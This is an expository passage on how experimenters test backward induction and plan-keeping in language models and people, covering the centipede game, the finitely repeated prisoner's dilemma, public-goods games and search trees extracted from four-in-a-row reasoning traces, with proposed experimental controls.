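This game can also test whether the model keeps to a plan. Alice would do better if she could convince Bob that she will go down at the last stage on the left. Bob would then continue, because he would get 6 instead of 3, and Alice would get 3 instead of the 2 she gets by going right. But once Bob has continued, she can get 6 by going up. An experimenter could have the model play Alice against a program playing Bob, and ask the model to state its plan privately before announcing it to Bob. If the model sincerely plans to go down but then goes up, it has broken its plan, even if it could explain in an exam why Alice would be tempted to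 go up.

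## The centipede game

In the three-round exam game, a model could get each later step right and still choose the wrong first move. The centipede game has more steps, and theorists disagree about whether rational players would follow its backward-induction solution. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981 to show how counter-intuitive backward induction can be, and Ken Binmore later named it after a version with 100 nodes.

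Two players take turns with a pot of points. On each turn, a player can take, which ends the game and gives her the larger share, or pass, which enlarges the pot and lets the other player decide. Here is a version with four nodes.

| Node | Who decides | A gets if the game ends here | B gets if the game ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
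| After a fourth pass | | 100 | 100 |

At node 4, B takes 120 rather than pass and get 100. At node 3, A therefore takes 90, because passing would leave her with 40. The same reasoning leads B to take 60 at node 2 rather than end up with 30, and A to take 30 at node 1 rather than end up with 20. The game ends at node 1 with 30 for A and 10 for B, although four passes would have given them 100 each.

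A small doubt that B will take at node 2 is enough to change A's first move. Let q be the probability that B passes at node 2. If A passes now and plans to take at node 3, she expects 20(1 − q) + 90q, which is more than the 30 she gets by taking now whenever q is above 1/7.

### How people play

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first experiment. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, players took at the first node in 7 per cent of the four-node games, 1 per cent of the six-node games and 15 per cent of the games with higher stakes. A Caltech magazine article reports that only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity. Nine passed even at the fourth node, where passing could only cost them money.

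McKelvey and Palfrey explain this by supposing that players are unsure what their opponents want. If a few people are altruists who always pass, a selfish player can gain by passing early and letting her opponent think she might be one of them. As the pot grows, pretending puts more money at risk, so selfish players take more often, as the participants did. But altruism cannot be the whole explanation. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists many replications, including some in which the pot never grows, so passing cannot benefit both players.

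*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) extended the game above to six nodes and showed that the ending matters to people. Taking gives A 150 and B 50 at node 5, and A 60 and B 180 at node 6. If the players pass at all six nodes, both get nothing in the "zero-end" game (164 participants) and 140 each in the "fair-end" game (162 participants). Under backward induction, players should take at every node in both games, since B prefers 180 to either 0 or 140.

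In the zero-end game, the share of players who took rose by about 12 percentage points with each node, and most games ended early. In the fair-end game, the share stayed near 20 per cent, and many games reached the equal split. Against opponents who take 20 per cent of the time, even a selfish player should pass until her last turn. At node 4, for example, passing is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 180 = 154 to B, while taking is worth 120. Much of the apparent failure of backward induction may therefore be a good reply to how other people play.

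### What a pass tells the other player

The philosophical objection to the solution concerns what B should think at node 2 of the four-node game. Under the solution, A takes at node 1, so B reaches node 2 only if she has departed from the solution. His reason for taking there is that he expects A to take at node 3. He expects this because he assumes that she is selfish and reasons backward, but her pass is evidence against that assumption. If he now thinks the probability that she will pass again is above one third, he should pass too. A might foresee this and pass at node 1 for selfish reasons, but then her pass is not evidence of unselfishness, and B should take after all.

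Robert Aumann defended the solution with a proof in 1995. He assumed common knowledge of rationality, which means that the players are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. It follows that B would take at node 4, that A, knowing this, would take at node 3, and so on back to the start. On Aumann's account, A takes at node 1, so the puzzle about node 2 never comes up in play. A pass would mean only that the players lacked the common knowledge he assumed, and he did not claim that real players have it.

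Philip Reny argued in 1992 that once A has passed, the players' rationality can no longer be common knowledge. Yet the solution relies on that common knowledge to determine what B would do next. Similarly, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) observe in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* that a player in a part of the game that the solution excludes cannot fully know the solution, because that would conflict with her being there.

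Robert Stalnaker argued that B's choice at node 2 depends on how he would revise his beliefs if A passed at node 1, and that rationality alone does not determine that revision. B could conclude that A made a mistake and will take next time, or that she is the kind of player who passes. If both players know in advance that he would draw the second conclusion, a rational A can pass.

Aumann's proof is valid, but in it B's choice at node 2 depends only on what the players know at the start, whereas Stalnaker lets B learn from reaching that node. Stalnaker's version seems closer to the situation of a real decision-maker being tested, who has only the evidence at hand. His objection does not apply at node 4, where B compares 120 with 100 and does not have to predict what anyone else will do. A selfish player who passes there is therefore making a mistake, although she can have good reasons to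 pass at node 1.

Fourny and colleagues propose a different solution for players who believe that the others would have foreseen whatever they choose. It never selects an outcome when another would be better for both players, so it rules out taking at node 1. That belief is strange to hold about a stranger, but less so for two copies of the same language model, because reasoning that leads one copy to pass may well lead the other to pass too.

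### Eight language models at six nodes

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on the zero-end and fair-end games with their reasoning modes switched off. The prompt listed all the payoffs, called the two actions X and Y, and asked about one node at a time. The researchers measured each model's chance of taking from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. They also gave the models the comprehension test used in the experiment with people.

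| Model | How it played | Chance of passing the comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Took almost every time at most nodes | Below 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Took almost every time at most nodes | Below 23% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Took almost every time at most nodes | Above 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | Always took from node 3 onwards | Above 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Took less often at node 4, and at node 6 of the fair-end game | Below 23% |
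| Llama 3.3 70B | Took less often at node 4, and at node 6 of the fair-end game | Above 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | Always passed in the fair-end game; took mainly in the second half of the zero-end game | Above 97% |

The eighth model, Qwen3.5-27B, also passed the test. For most models, the ending made much less difference than it did for people.

GPT-5.4 Nano's play looks like the textbook solution, but the model almost always got the comprehension question about B's payoff wrong. If B passes at node 2 and A then takes, B receives 30 points, and B has to compare that 30 with 60 to solve the game. Nano therefore probably took for some other reason. Gemma's play is better evidence of backward induction because Gemma understood the payoffs, but understanding them is only a first step.

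#### The effect of social-value prompts

The researchers also tried to make the models play more like the varied group of people in the earlier experiment. Those participants had chosen between ways of dividing points with another person, and their choices gave each of them a social value orientation score, in degrees. The score is 8 for someone who always maximises her own points and helps the other person when that doesn't reduce them, and 37 for someone who always picks the most equal division. Saponara and colleagues put a participant's choices and score in the prompt and told the model to act accordingly.

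They then fitted a curve for each node to the answers of all eight models. The curves give these chances of taking for the two scores.

| Node | Zero-end, score 8 | Zero-end, score 37 | Fair-end, score 8 | Fair-end, score 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 (B) | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 (A) | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 (B) | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 (A) | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
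| 6 (B) | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

More generous profiles made taking less likely everywhere except at the end of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing, so generosity is a reason to take. The probability of passing there was still 7 to 10 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much of the behaviour is error. At the last node of the fair-end game, a model told that it maximises its own points should take 180 over 140, since no opponent can interfere, but its chance of taking on the curve is only 54 per cent. The averages combine models that behaved very differently, so they do not show which ones made this mistake.

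These prompts reduced the average gap between the models' choices and people's by 25 per cent in the zero-end game and 36 per cent in the fair-end game. But in the zero-end game, a program that randomly chose to take half the time still resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did.

A model that follows such a prompt is doing what it was told, as with the child persona in the marshmallow test. The researchers found little sign that stable social preferences drove the models' unprompted play. When the models divided points themselves, the scores shifted with the order of the options and, on average, did not predict how the models played the centipede game.

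### Telling backward induction from a habit of taking

A program with the single rule "always take" would match the backward-induction solution in both of these games. The same weakness affects a measure in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on many games, including centipede games with 6 and 10 nodes. The paper defines compliance with backward induction as the share of rounds in which a model takes at the node where the game ends under that solution, so the one-rule program would score 100 per cent. The published results do not separate the two lengths, but combine them with guessing and money-request games into a score for strategic depth, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. In each of three pairs of models, the version that reasons before answering scored higher.

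Passing is equally hard to interpret, because a generous player can reach it by backward induction. Suppose each player values one of the other's points at w of their own, and both know this. At node 6 of the fair-end game, taking is worth 180 + 60w to B and passing is worth 140 + 140w, so B passes if w is above one half. By backward induction, both players then pass at every earlier node too. In the zero-end game, B takes at node 6, but both players pass at every earlier node if w is above about 0.69. GPT-5.1's play roughly fits this pattern, so it may have been looking ahead to the ending, even though its play looks the least like the textbook solution of any model in the table.

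An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing only the payoffs after the last pass. The zero and fair endings do not help with a selfish player, because both have the same solution. In the four-node game, the following three endings would separate them. The prompt should specify that only the model's own points count and that the opponent is a program that also maximises its own points and expects the model to do the same.

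| After a fourth pass | Node 4 (B) | Node 3 (A) | Node 2 (B) | Node 1 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 100, B gets 100 | Take | Take | Take | Take |
| A gets 100, B gets 130 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A gets 80, B gets 130 | Pass | Take | Take | Take |

With the second ending, B prefers 130 to 120, so A can expect 100 and both players pass at every node. With the third, B would still pass at node 4, but that would leave A with 80, so A would rather take 90 at node 3, and A's best first move is again to take. A model that always takes gets the second ending wrong, and one that passes whenever the final pot is large gets the first and third wrong. A model whose first move is right in all three cases has very likely reasoned backward from the end, particularly if it also succeeds with new numbers.

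Hu and colleagues mention a simpler check, a class of centipede games in which passing is always right. For example, the payoffs to A and B could be 10 and 0 if A takes at node 1, then 15 and 25, 40 and 30, and 45 and 55 for taking at the next three nodes, and 70 and 60 if nobody takes. Passing at node 1 gives A at least 15, even if B takes immediately, while taking gives A only 10. A model that takes anyway is probably following a habit, but a model can choose correctly by looking just one step ahead.

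Varying the length of the game can show how far ahead a model looks. In the six-node game, both players should always pass if the last pass leads to 160 for A and 190 for B, but A should take at node 1 if it leads to 140 for A and 190 for B. The experimenter can add nodes and adjust the ending to create the same contrast in longer games. If a model's first move changes correctly with the ending in a four-node game but doesn't change in a ten-node game, the model has probably stopped tracing the chain somewhere in between.

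### Choices made in advance and on arrival

The centipede game can also test time consistency, because players can state their choices before the game starts. Hu and colleagues had 192 people play six different six-node games in three ways. With the direct response method, people chose only when they reached a node. With the full strategy method, they chose in advance for all three of their nodes. With the reduced strategy method, they picked one of four plans: take at their first, second or third node, or never take.

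To compare the methods, the researchers paired each person with the same opponent each time and worked out where the game would end. They recorded the end point as 7 if neither player chose to take.

| Method | Average end of the game |
|---|---|
| Direct response | 3.859 |
| Full strategy | 3.861 |
| Reduced strategy | 4.002 |

On average, people ended the game at the same point whether they planned node by node or chose on arriving at each node. Choosing from a list of four plans made them wait significantly longer, although the list describes the same game. The researchers' explanation starts with a player who chooses at random. She takes at her first node half the time when she has two options there, but only a quarter of the time when she picks from four plans. More thoughtful players expect this and also wait longer. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but the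 larger effects it predicted in three of the games did not appear in the data.

As with the Purdue students, the averages may be equal even though individuals switched. People also always used the direct method last, after practising with the other two, so experience could have hidden a difference. Under the direct method, a player reaches her later nodes only if both players have passed, so it yielded 2,160 choices, compared with 3,456 for the full strategy method.

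Like the full strategy method, the October study of language models covered every node, but it used a separate call for each one and gave the model a supposed history of play. At node 3 the prompt included "At decision node 1 you chose Y", meaning that the model had passed, even if the model almost always takes at node 1. This is a reasonable way to test sequential rationality, which also applies at nodes a player never expected to reach. It does not test time consistency, because the model never made a plan for the whole game.

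To add that test, an experimenter could have the model play A and state privately, in one prompt, whether it would take at nodes 1, 3 and 5 if the game got that far. A program playing B would then pass at nodes 2 and 4, and the model would choose again at each node it reached. A learns something about B when he passes at node 2, but her plan for node 3 already assumed that he would, so his pass gives her no reason to change the plan. The experimenter should offer the same two options at each node during planning as during play, because Hu and colleagues found that offering a list of whole plans changes the answers. The comparison at node 3 should include only runs in which the model planned to pass at node 1 and did so.

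The fair-end game suits this purpose better because it gives a generous player a reason to plan on passing all the way. At node 5, A can take 150 or pass and hope for an equal split of 140 each. A model that planned to pass there but takes the 150 has broken its plan, even though taking is the correct move for a selfish player.

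## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

Like the centipede game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a backward-induction solution that leaves both players worse off than they could be. Two players play the same game for a fixed number of rounds, and in each round they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earns in a round, using the payoffs from Affonso's test of 25 language models.

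| | The opponent cooperates | The opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose both players know that there are ten rounds, and each wants only to earn as many points as possible. In round 10, a player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. The opponent has no later round in which to punish her, so she should defect whatever she expects the opponent to do.

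In round 9, each player knows that both will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, which will give each of them 1 more point. With that point included, defecting earns 6 points instead of 4 if the opponent cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the opponent defects. The same reasoning applies in round 8, with 2 points to come, in round 7, with 3, and so on back to round 1. Both players therefore defect throughout and finish with 10 points each, although cooperating throughout would have given them 30 each.

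Only in round 10 can she choose without predicting anything about the opponent. In round 9, she also has to expect that the opponent will defect in round 10 even if she cooperates now, and each earlier round requires a longer chain of such expectations. (The dispute over whether a player should keep these expectations after an unexpected move applies here as it does in the centipede game.)

The round in which a player first defects can therefore show how far back she has reasoned. Suppose she believes that her opponent will cooperate until she defects and then never cooperate again, a rule called grim trigger. Her best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. If she realises that the opponent will also defect in round 10, cooperating for nine rounds would earn only 27 + 1 = 28, while defecting from round 9 would earn 24 + 5 + 1 = 30.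 Each further step of this reasoning moves the first defection one round earlier, so it takes ten steps to reach round 1.

### Cooperation rates over ten rounds

Affonso's study covered 38 games and models from seven developers. Each prompt stated the payoffs in words, listed the earlier rounds, and gave the current round and the total number of rounds, as in "This is round 1 of 10". The program labeled the two options with neutral letters and randomly varied the letters and their order.

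The endgame results come from 7,668 sequences of ten rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs. Nine frontier models played only the programs, usually once each. The programs included grim trigger, constant cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The table gives the percentage of sequences in which selected models cooperated. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

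| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

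Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round 9 and fell to zero in round 10, the last round. GPT-5 Nano's rate did not exceed 2.7 per cent in any round. In the studies Affonso cites, people typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, so Opus cooperated far more often in that round than people do, and Gemini less often.

Affonso sorts the models into "terminal cooperators" such as Opus, "strategic exploiters" such as Gemini 3 Pro, and "unconditional defectors" such as GPT-5 Nano. Several models fit none of these types. A model counts as an exploiter only if it cooperates more than half the time in round 9. This rule excludes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both stopped or nearly stopped cooperating in round 10.

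With 72 sequences, the margin of error for Opus is about 11 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between Opus and Gemini. A more serious uncertainty is which games the rates cover. The paper says the rates pool ten "cooperation games", only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but it labels the same rates as prisoner's dilemma results in one figure. In one of the other games, two players harvest a shared stock that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Selfish players should stay within that limit even in the last round, so restraint there would not be a failure of backward induction.

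### What the last round reveals about reasoning

Affonso concludes that the Gemini 3 models "have internalised the game-theoretic logic of finite repetition" more fully than their overall cooperation suggests. But to defect in round 10, a model only has to see that defecting earns a higher payoff in that round (5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). A model that reasoned one step further would also start defecting in round 9, but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in exactly the same share of sequences in round 9 as in round 8. Its sudden drop in cooperation in round 10 therefore fits one step of reasoning, or a simple rule of cooperating until the last round.

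A perfect reasoner would not necessarily have defected earlier than Gemini did. Affonso compares Gemini's play with an equilibrium that David Kreps and colleagues described in 1982, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. Like passing in the centipede game, this strategy can make sense if the player is unsure what kind of opponent she faces.

How unsure she has to be depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose n rounds remain, and she thinks her opponent follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise defects in every remaining round. If the opponent follows grim trigger, she can cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2(n − 1) points more than defecting from now on. If the opponent defects, she loses 1 point by cooperating now and can defect from the next round. Cooperating is therefore better if 2(n − 1)p is greater than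 1 − p, that is, if p is above 1/(2n − 1). With ten rounds left, p must be above 1/19. With two rounds left, it must be above 1/3, and in the last round no probability is high enough.

Gemini 3 Pro did face programs that reciprocate, and against grim trigger or tit-for-tat it could earn at most 32 points, by defecting only in round 10. Against constant cooperation it would have earned more by defecting from the start, but the prompt did not identify the program. Its cooperation in rounds 1 to 9 was therefore a reasonable bet and does not show that it failed to reason backward.

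#### Defecting from the start

GPT-5 Nano's choices are the closest to the textbook solution, but they may involve the least reasoning. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so a model that treats each round as the only one will defect all ten times. Backward induction gives the same choices, but such a model reaches them without looking ahead to round 10. Against grim trigger, defecting every round earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, 18 fewer than Gemini's approach.

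Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" 2.7 times per 1,000 words, three times as often as Opus. That may mean that it recognised the game, but the word can also refer to the equilibrium of a single round. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a game with no known end, because backward induction then has no last round to start from, while the comparison within a single round is unchanged.

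#### Cooperating to the end

Building a reputation cannot explain why Opus cooperated in round 10, since there were no later rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they wrote about fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. Affonso also acknowledges that the models may not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

Concern for the other player is a possible reason, but its simplest form does not fit well. Suppose a model values each of the opponent's points at w of its own. In round 10, it should cooperate with an opponent it expects to cooperate if 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. It should cooperate with an opponent it expects to defect if 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. A model with a high enough w to return cooperation in the last round should therefore cooperate with a defector too.

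Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after the opponent defected. This looks more like reciprocity than general kindness, but the choices in round 10 alone would be a better test, because in early rounds even a generous player might retaliate to bring the opponent back to cooperation.

It also suggests that Opus may simply have been returning each opponent's last move without considering how many rounds remained. If Opus responded to the previous move in round 10 as it did on average, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time, the figure that Affonso attributes to a lasting value, as long as about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Reporting the round 10 choices separately by whether the opponent had just cooperated or defected would help, but it would still not show whether Opus had noticed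 the end and cooperated anyway.

### Games without a fixed last round

One way to test whether a known last round affects a model's play is to remove it. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that both players follow grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns an expected total of 3/(1 − δ), while defecting now earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is one half or more. Selfish players can therefore keep cooperating, although constant defection is also an equilibrium.

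An uncertain end does not always have this effect, as the table shows.

| What both players know about the end | Prediction for selfish players |
|---|---|
| There are exactly ten rounds | Defection throughout |
| The number of rounds is random but never above 15 | Defection throughout, because round 15 would certainly be the last |
| Another round always follows with probability δ | Cooperation is possible if δ is high enough |
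| They know nothing about it | Depends on what each player believes |

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared games with a known last round to games that end at random, using the instructions and payoffs of an earlier experiment with people. They matched the games by average length, pairing a continuation probability of 0.75 with a fixed length of four rounds. Their six models are long out of date, but the comparison is useful because a game with a continuation probability of 0 is the same as a game with one fixed round. The last column is a simple average for the four models not made by Anthropic.

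| Stated ending | People | All six models | Without the two Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% | 9% |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9% | 33% | 9% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% | 16% |
| Continues with probability 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 20% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% | 18% |
| Continues with probability 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 14% |

People cooperated at similar rates whether the game was described as a single round or as having a continuation probability of 0, and much more when it might go on. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned continuation, even with a probability of 0. Zheng and colleagues infer that mentioning the future may have influenced the models too strongly. The difference came from the Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 37.5 per cent of one-round games but in all 32 of its choices when the continuation probability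 was 0. A random ending had no consistent effect on the other four models.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models from other developers, cooperated in at most 9 per cent of their choices under any ending. With the payoffs in this experiment, players can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.54, so they could have done so at 0.75. Constant defection is also an equilibrium at 0.75, so the two models were not necessarily wrong to defect. But their defection hardly depended on whether there was a last round, so it is weak evidence that they reasoned backward from the last round.

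These averages cover whole games, so they cannot show whether cooperation fell in the last of the four rounds.

#### A model that responds to the type of ending

Telling a model when a game will end can change how much it cooperates without making it adjust as the end approaches. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports this result for a ten-round game in which each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group receives 1.6 in total. Selfish players should contribute nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in any earlier round.

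The models came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, now well out of date, and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. One set of prompts announced ten rounds, and another said that there was no fixed end and that each round would be followed by another with probability 0.8. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when there was no fixed end, depending on how random the sampling was. A continuation probability of 0.8 gives only five rounds on average, so the model was not responding to a longer expected game. The smaller models contributed about the same amount in both cases.

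When the prompt added "This is the final round", the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the sampling settings. People in the experiment that Teo used for comparison reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo concludes that a model picks a level of cooperation to suit the general type of game and keeps to it rather than working backward from the end.

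The finding probably does not carry over to larger models, as Teo acknowledges, since GPT-4.1 and the Gemini models reacted sharply to the last round in Affonso's study. The prompts may also have made the task harder, because they asked only for a number and did not invite the model to reason first. The published example of the last-round prompt also announces the last round after only two rounds of a game that is supposed to last ten. If the actual runs used such short histories, a model might reasonably not have treated the round as the last.

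### A last round that the models could not see

Backward induction is not a valid benchmark if the players do not know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in their own earlier work. They had seven models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Affonso's payoffs and exchange messages before every choice. The first version of the paper described a game of 7 to 15 rounds in which the players knew the maximum. Selfish players in such a game should defect throughout, so the paper treated cooperation as a departure from the solution.

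When Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the transcripts, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt had shown only the current round number. The models therefore had no way to know that the game would not continue for much longer. If a player thinks another round is likely enough, cooperating with an opponent who reciprocates is a good strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison. The high cooperation rate, still about 90 per cent in rounds 11 to 15, is interesting but is not a failure of backward induction.

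The same audit found another error that could easily be mistaken for an endgame effect. The program limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often reached this limit before giving an answer, and the program recorded every empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 choices. The first version of the paper had described Kimi K2 as showing "strategic defection timing". In the recorded data, average cooperation across all models fell to 76 per cent, but most of that decline disappeared when the researchers removed the empty answers.

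This error is less likely to have affected Affonso's results, because the program allowed at least 4,096 tokens and excluded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

### Controls for an endgame test

A valid test must state the number of rounds and confirm that the model has understood it, for example by asking in a separate call how many rounds remain. It should give the model enough tokens to reason, treat empty answers as missing data, and report their number for each round. As in the centipede game, the prompt should specify that only the model's own points count.

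An experimenter can isolate the effect of the ending by saving a transcript with nine rounds of mutual cooperation and sampling the next choice several hundred times under different endings. The experimenter would tell the model that this is round 10 of 10, that it is round 10 of 20, or that another round will follow with probability 0.9. The opponent's past behaviour is identical in all three conditions, so it cannot explain a difference between them. If Opus cooperated equally often in all three, its cooperation in the last round would look like a habit of returning favours. If it cooperated somewhat less in round 10 of 10 but still did so in most samples, it would probably have taken the ending into account and cooperated for a reason other than habit.

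Changing the payoffs can reveal whether a model defects at the end out of habit. If mutual cooperation earns each player 6 points instead of 3, a player in the last round does better by cooperating with an opponent she expects to cooperate. A model that still defects in the tenth and last round, after nine rounds of cooperation, may be following a rule of defecting in the last round. Repeating the test with 5 and 20 rounds would show whether its first defection moves with the end of the game.

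None of these changes tests whether a model can apply backward induction to rounds before the last. To test this, the experimenter has to specify how the opponent behaves, because the best time to defect depends on it. In a ten-round game, the prompt could describe these four opponents.

| The opponent | Best round for the model's first defection |
|---|---|
| Follows grim trigger through round 10 | 10 |
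| Follows grim trigger but always defects in round 10 | 9 |
| Follows grim trigger but always defects from round 6 | 5 |
| Maximises its own points and expects the model to do the same | 1 |

A model will answer correctly for only the last opponent if it always defects, and for only the first if it considers just round 10. It could answer correctly for the two in between by defecting one round before the opponent does. If it also defects from round 1 against the last opponent, and still answers correctly when the payoffs and number of rounds change, it has very likely reasoned back through the whole game.

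Like the centipede game, this game can test time consistency. A player who expects grim trigger plans from the start to switch from cooperation to defection in round 10, so the switch alone doesn't show that a plan was broken. Before round 1, an experimenter could privately ask the model what it would do in round 10 if both players had cooperated until then, and have a program play the opponent and cooperate for nine rounds. The model would have broken its plan if it planned to cooperate in round 10 but then defected for the 5 points. If it planned to defect and did so, it would be time-consistent, even if it had promised its opponent to cooperate.

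## Look-ahead in four-in-a-row

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter has to infer how far ahead a model looked from the round in which it first defects. Many models also write out their reasoning, which can be searched for evidence of look-ahead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They found that models often wrote out replies and counter-replies, but their moves depended mostly on how the board looked immediately after each candidate move.

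### The game and the traces

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, whereas in Connect Four pieces drop to the bottom of a column. The first player to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. Four-in-a-row is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. Psychologists had also already studied how people plan in the game.

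Each pair of the 27 models played four games, 1,404 in total. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14 models, which produced 9,696 full traces and include DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. Suppose a trace contains a possible move at (2,4), two possible replies by the opponent at (1,3) and (2,2), and then an alternative move at (0,3). The tree has two candidate moves, with two replies under the first and none under the second. To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. On a scale where 1 means identical trees, GPT-5's trees scored 0.956, and they had the right maximum depth 98.6 per cent of the time.

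### Passing values back up a tree

Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B. The board looks worth 5 to her after A and 3 after B. The opponent has two replies to A, which would leave her with −2 or 4, and two replies to B, which would leave her with 2 or 3.

A myopic player compares 5 with 3 and picks A. A player who reasons backward expects the opponent to choose the reply that is worst for her. That makes A worth −2 and B worth 2, so she picks B. This procedure, called minimax, is backward induction for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

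Chen and colleagues used both ways of choosing as rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. The myopic rule scores the board right after each candidate move. The full-tree rule scores only the end points of the tree and passes the values back. A third rule, the discount rule, combines the two, scoring a move as (1 − γ) times its immediate value plus γ times the value passed back, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the example, A gets 5 − 7γ and B gets 3 − γ, so A scores higher if γ is below one third.

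Each rule makes a move's probability proportional to e raised to its value, which gives these predictions for the example.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Discount, γ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 69% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Full-tree (γ = 1) | −2 | 2 | 2% |

The researchers scored a real board by counting each player's unblocked twos, threes and fours in a row, with extra credit for central pieces. They fitted the weights separately for each model and measured how much probability each rule gave to the moves the model made.

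### Broad search and myopic choices

The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Models with larger trees won more often, but in a regression that included both depth and breadth (the number of candidate moves considered), only breadth predicted wins. The regression included only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it does not rule out a modest benefit from depth.

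Work on chess suggests the same conclusion. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracked two very small models during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. As training went on, the models' written searches became broader, but their maximum depth stayed about the same.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable trees. Only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on people, a rule with tree search predicted moves better than a myopic one.

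However, the myopic rule can include some foresight. An opponent with three in a row and an open end can win on her next move, and a formula that counts threes can account for this threat without simulating the move. A model that writes "if I don't block, they win at (2,6)" has looked two plies ahead, but the myopic rule may predict the block just as well. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more often. The results are therefore better evidence that models do not pass values back through the tree they write than that they ignore the future.

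#### Does the result depend on the formula?

To check whether their method could tell the two rules apart, the researchers generated artificial moves from each rule and fitted both rules to them. The rule that had generated the moves fit better in both tests for 12 of the 13 models. The exception, Kimi-K2-Instruct, had the least data.

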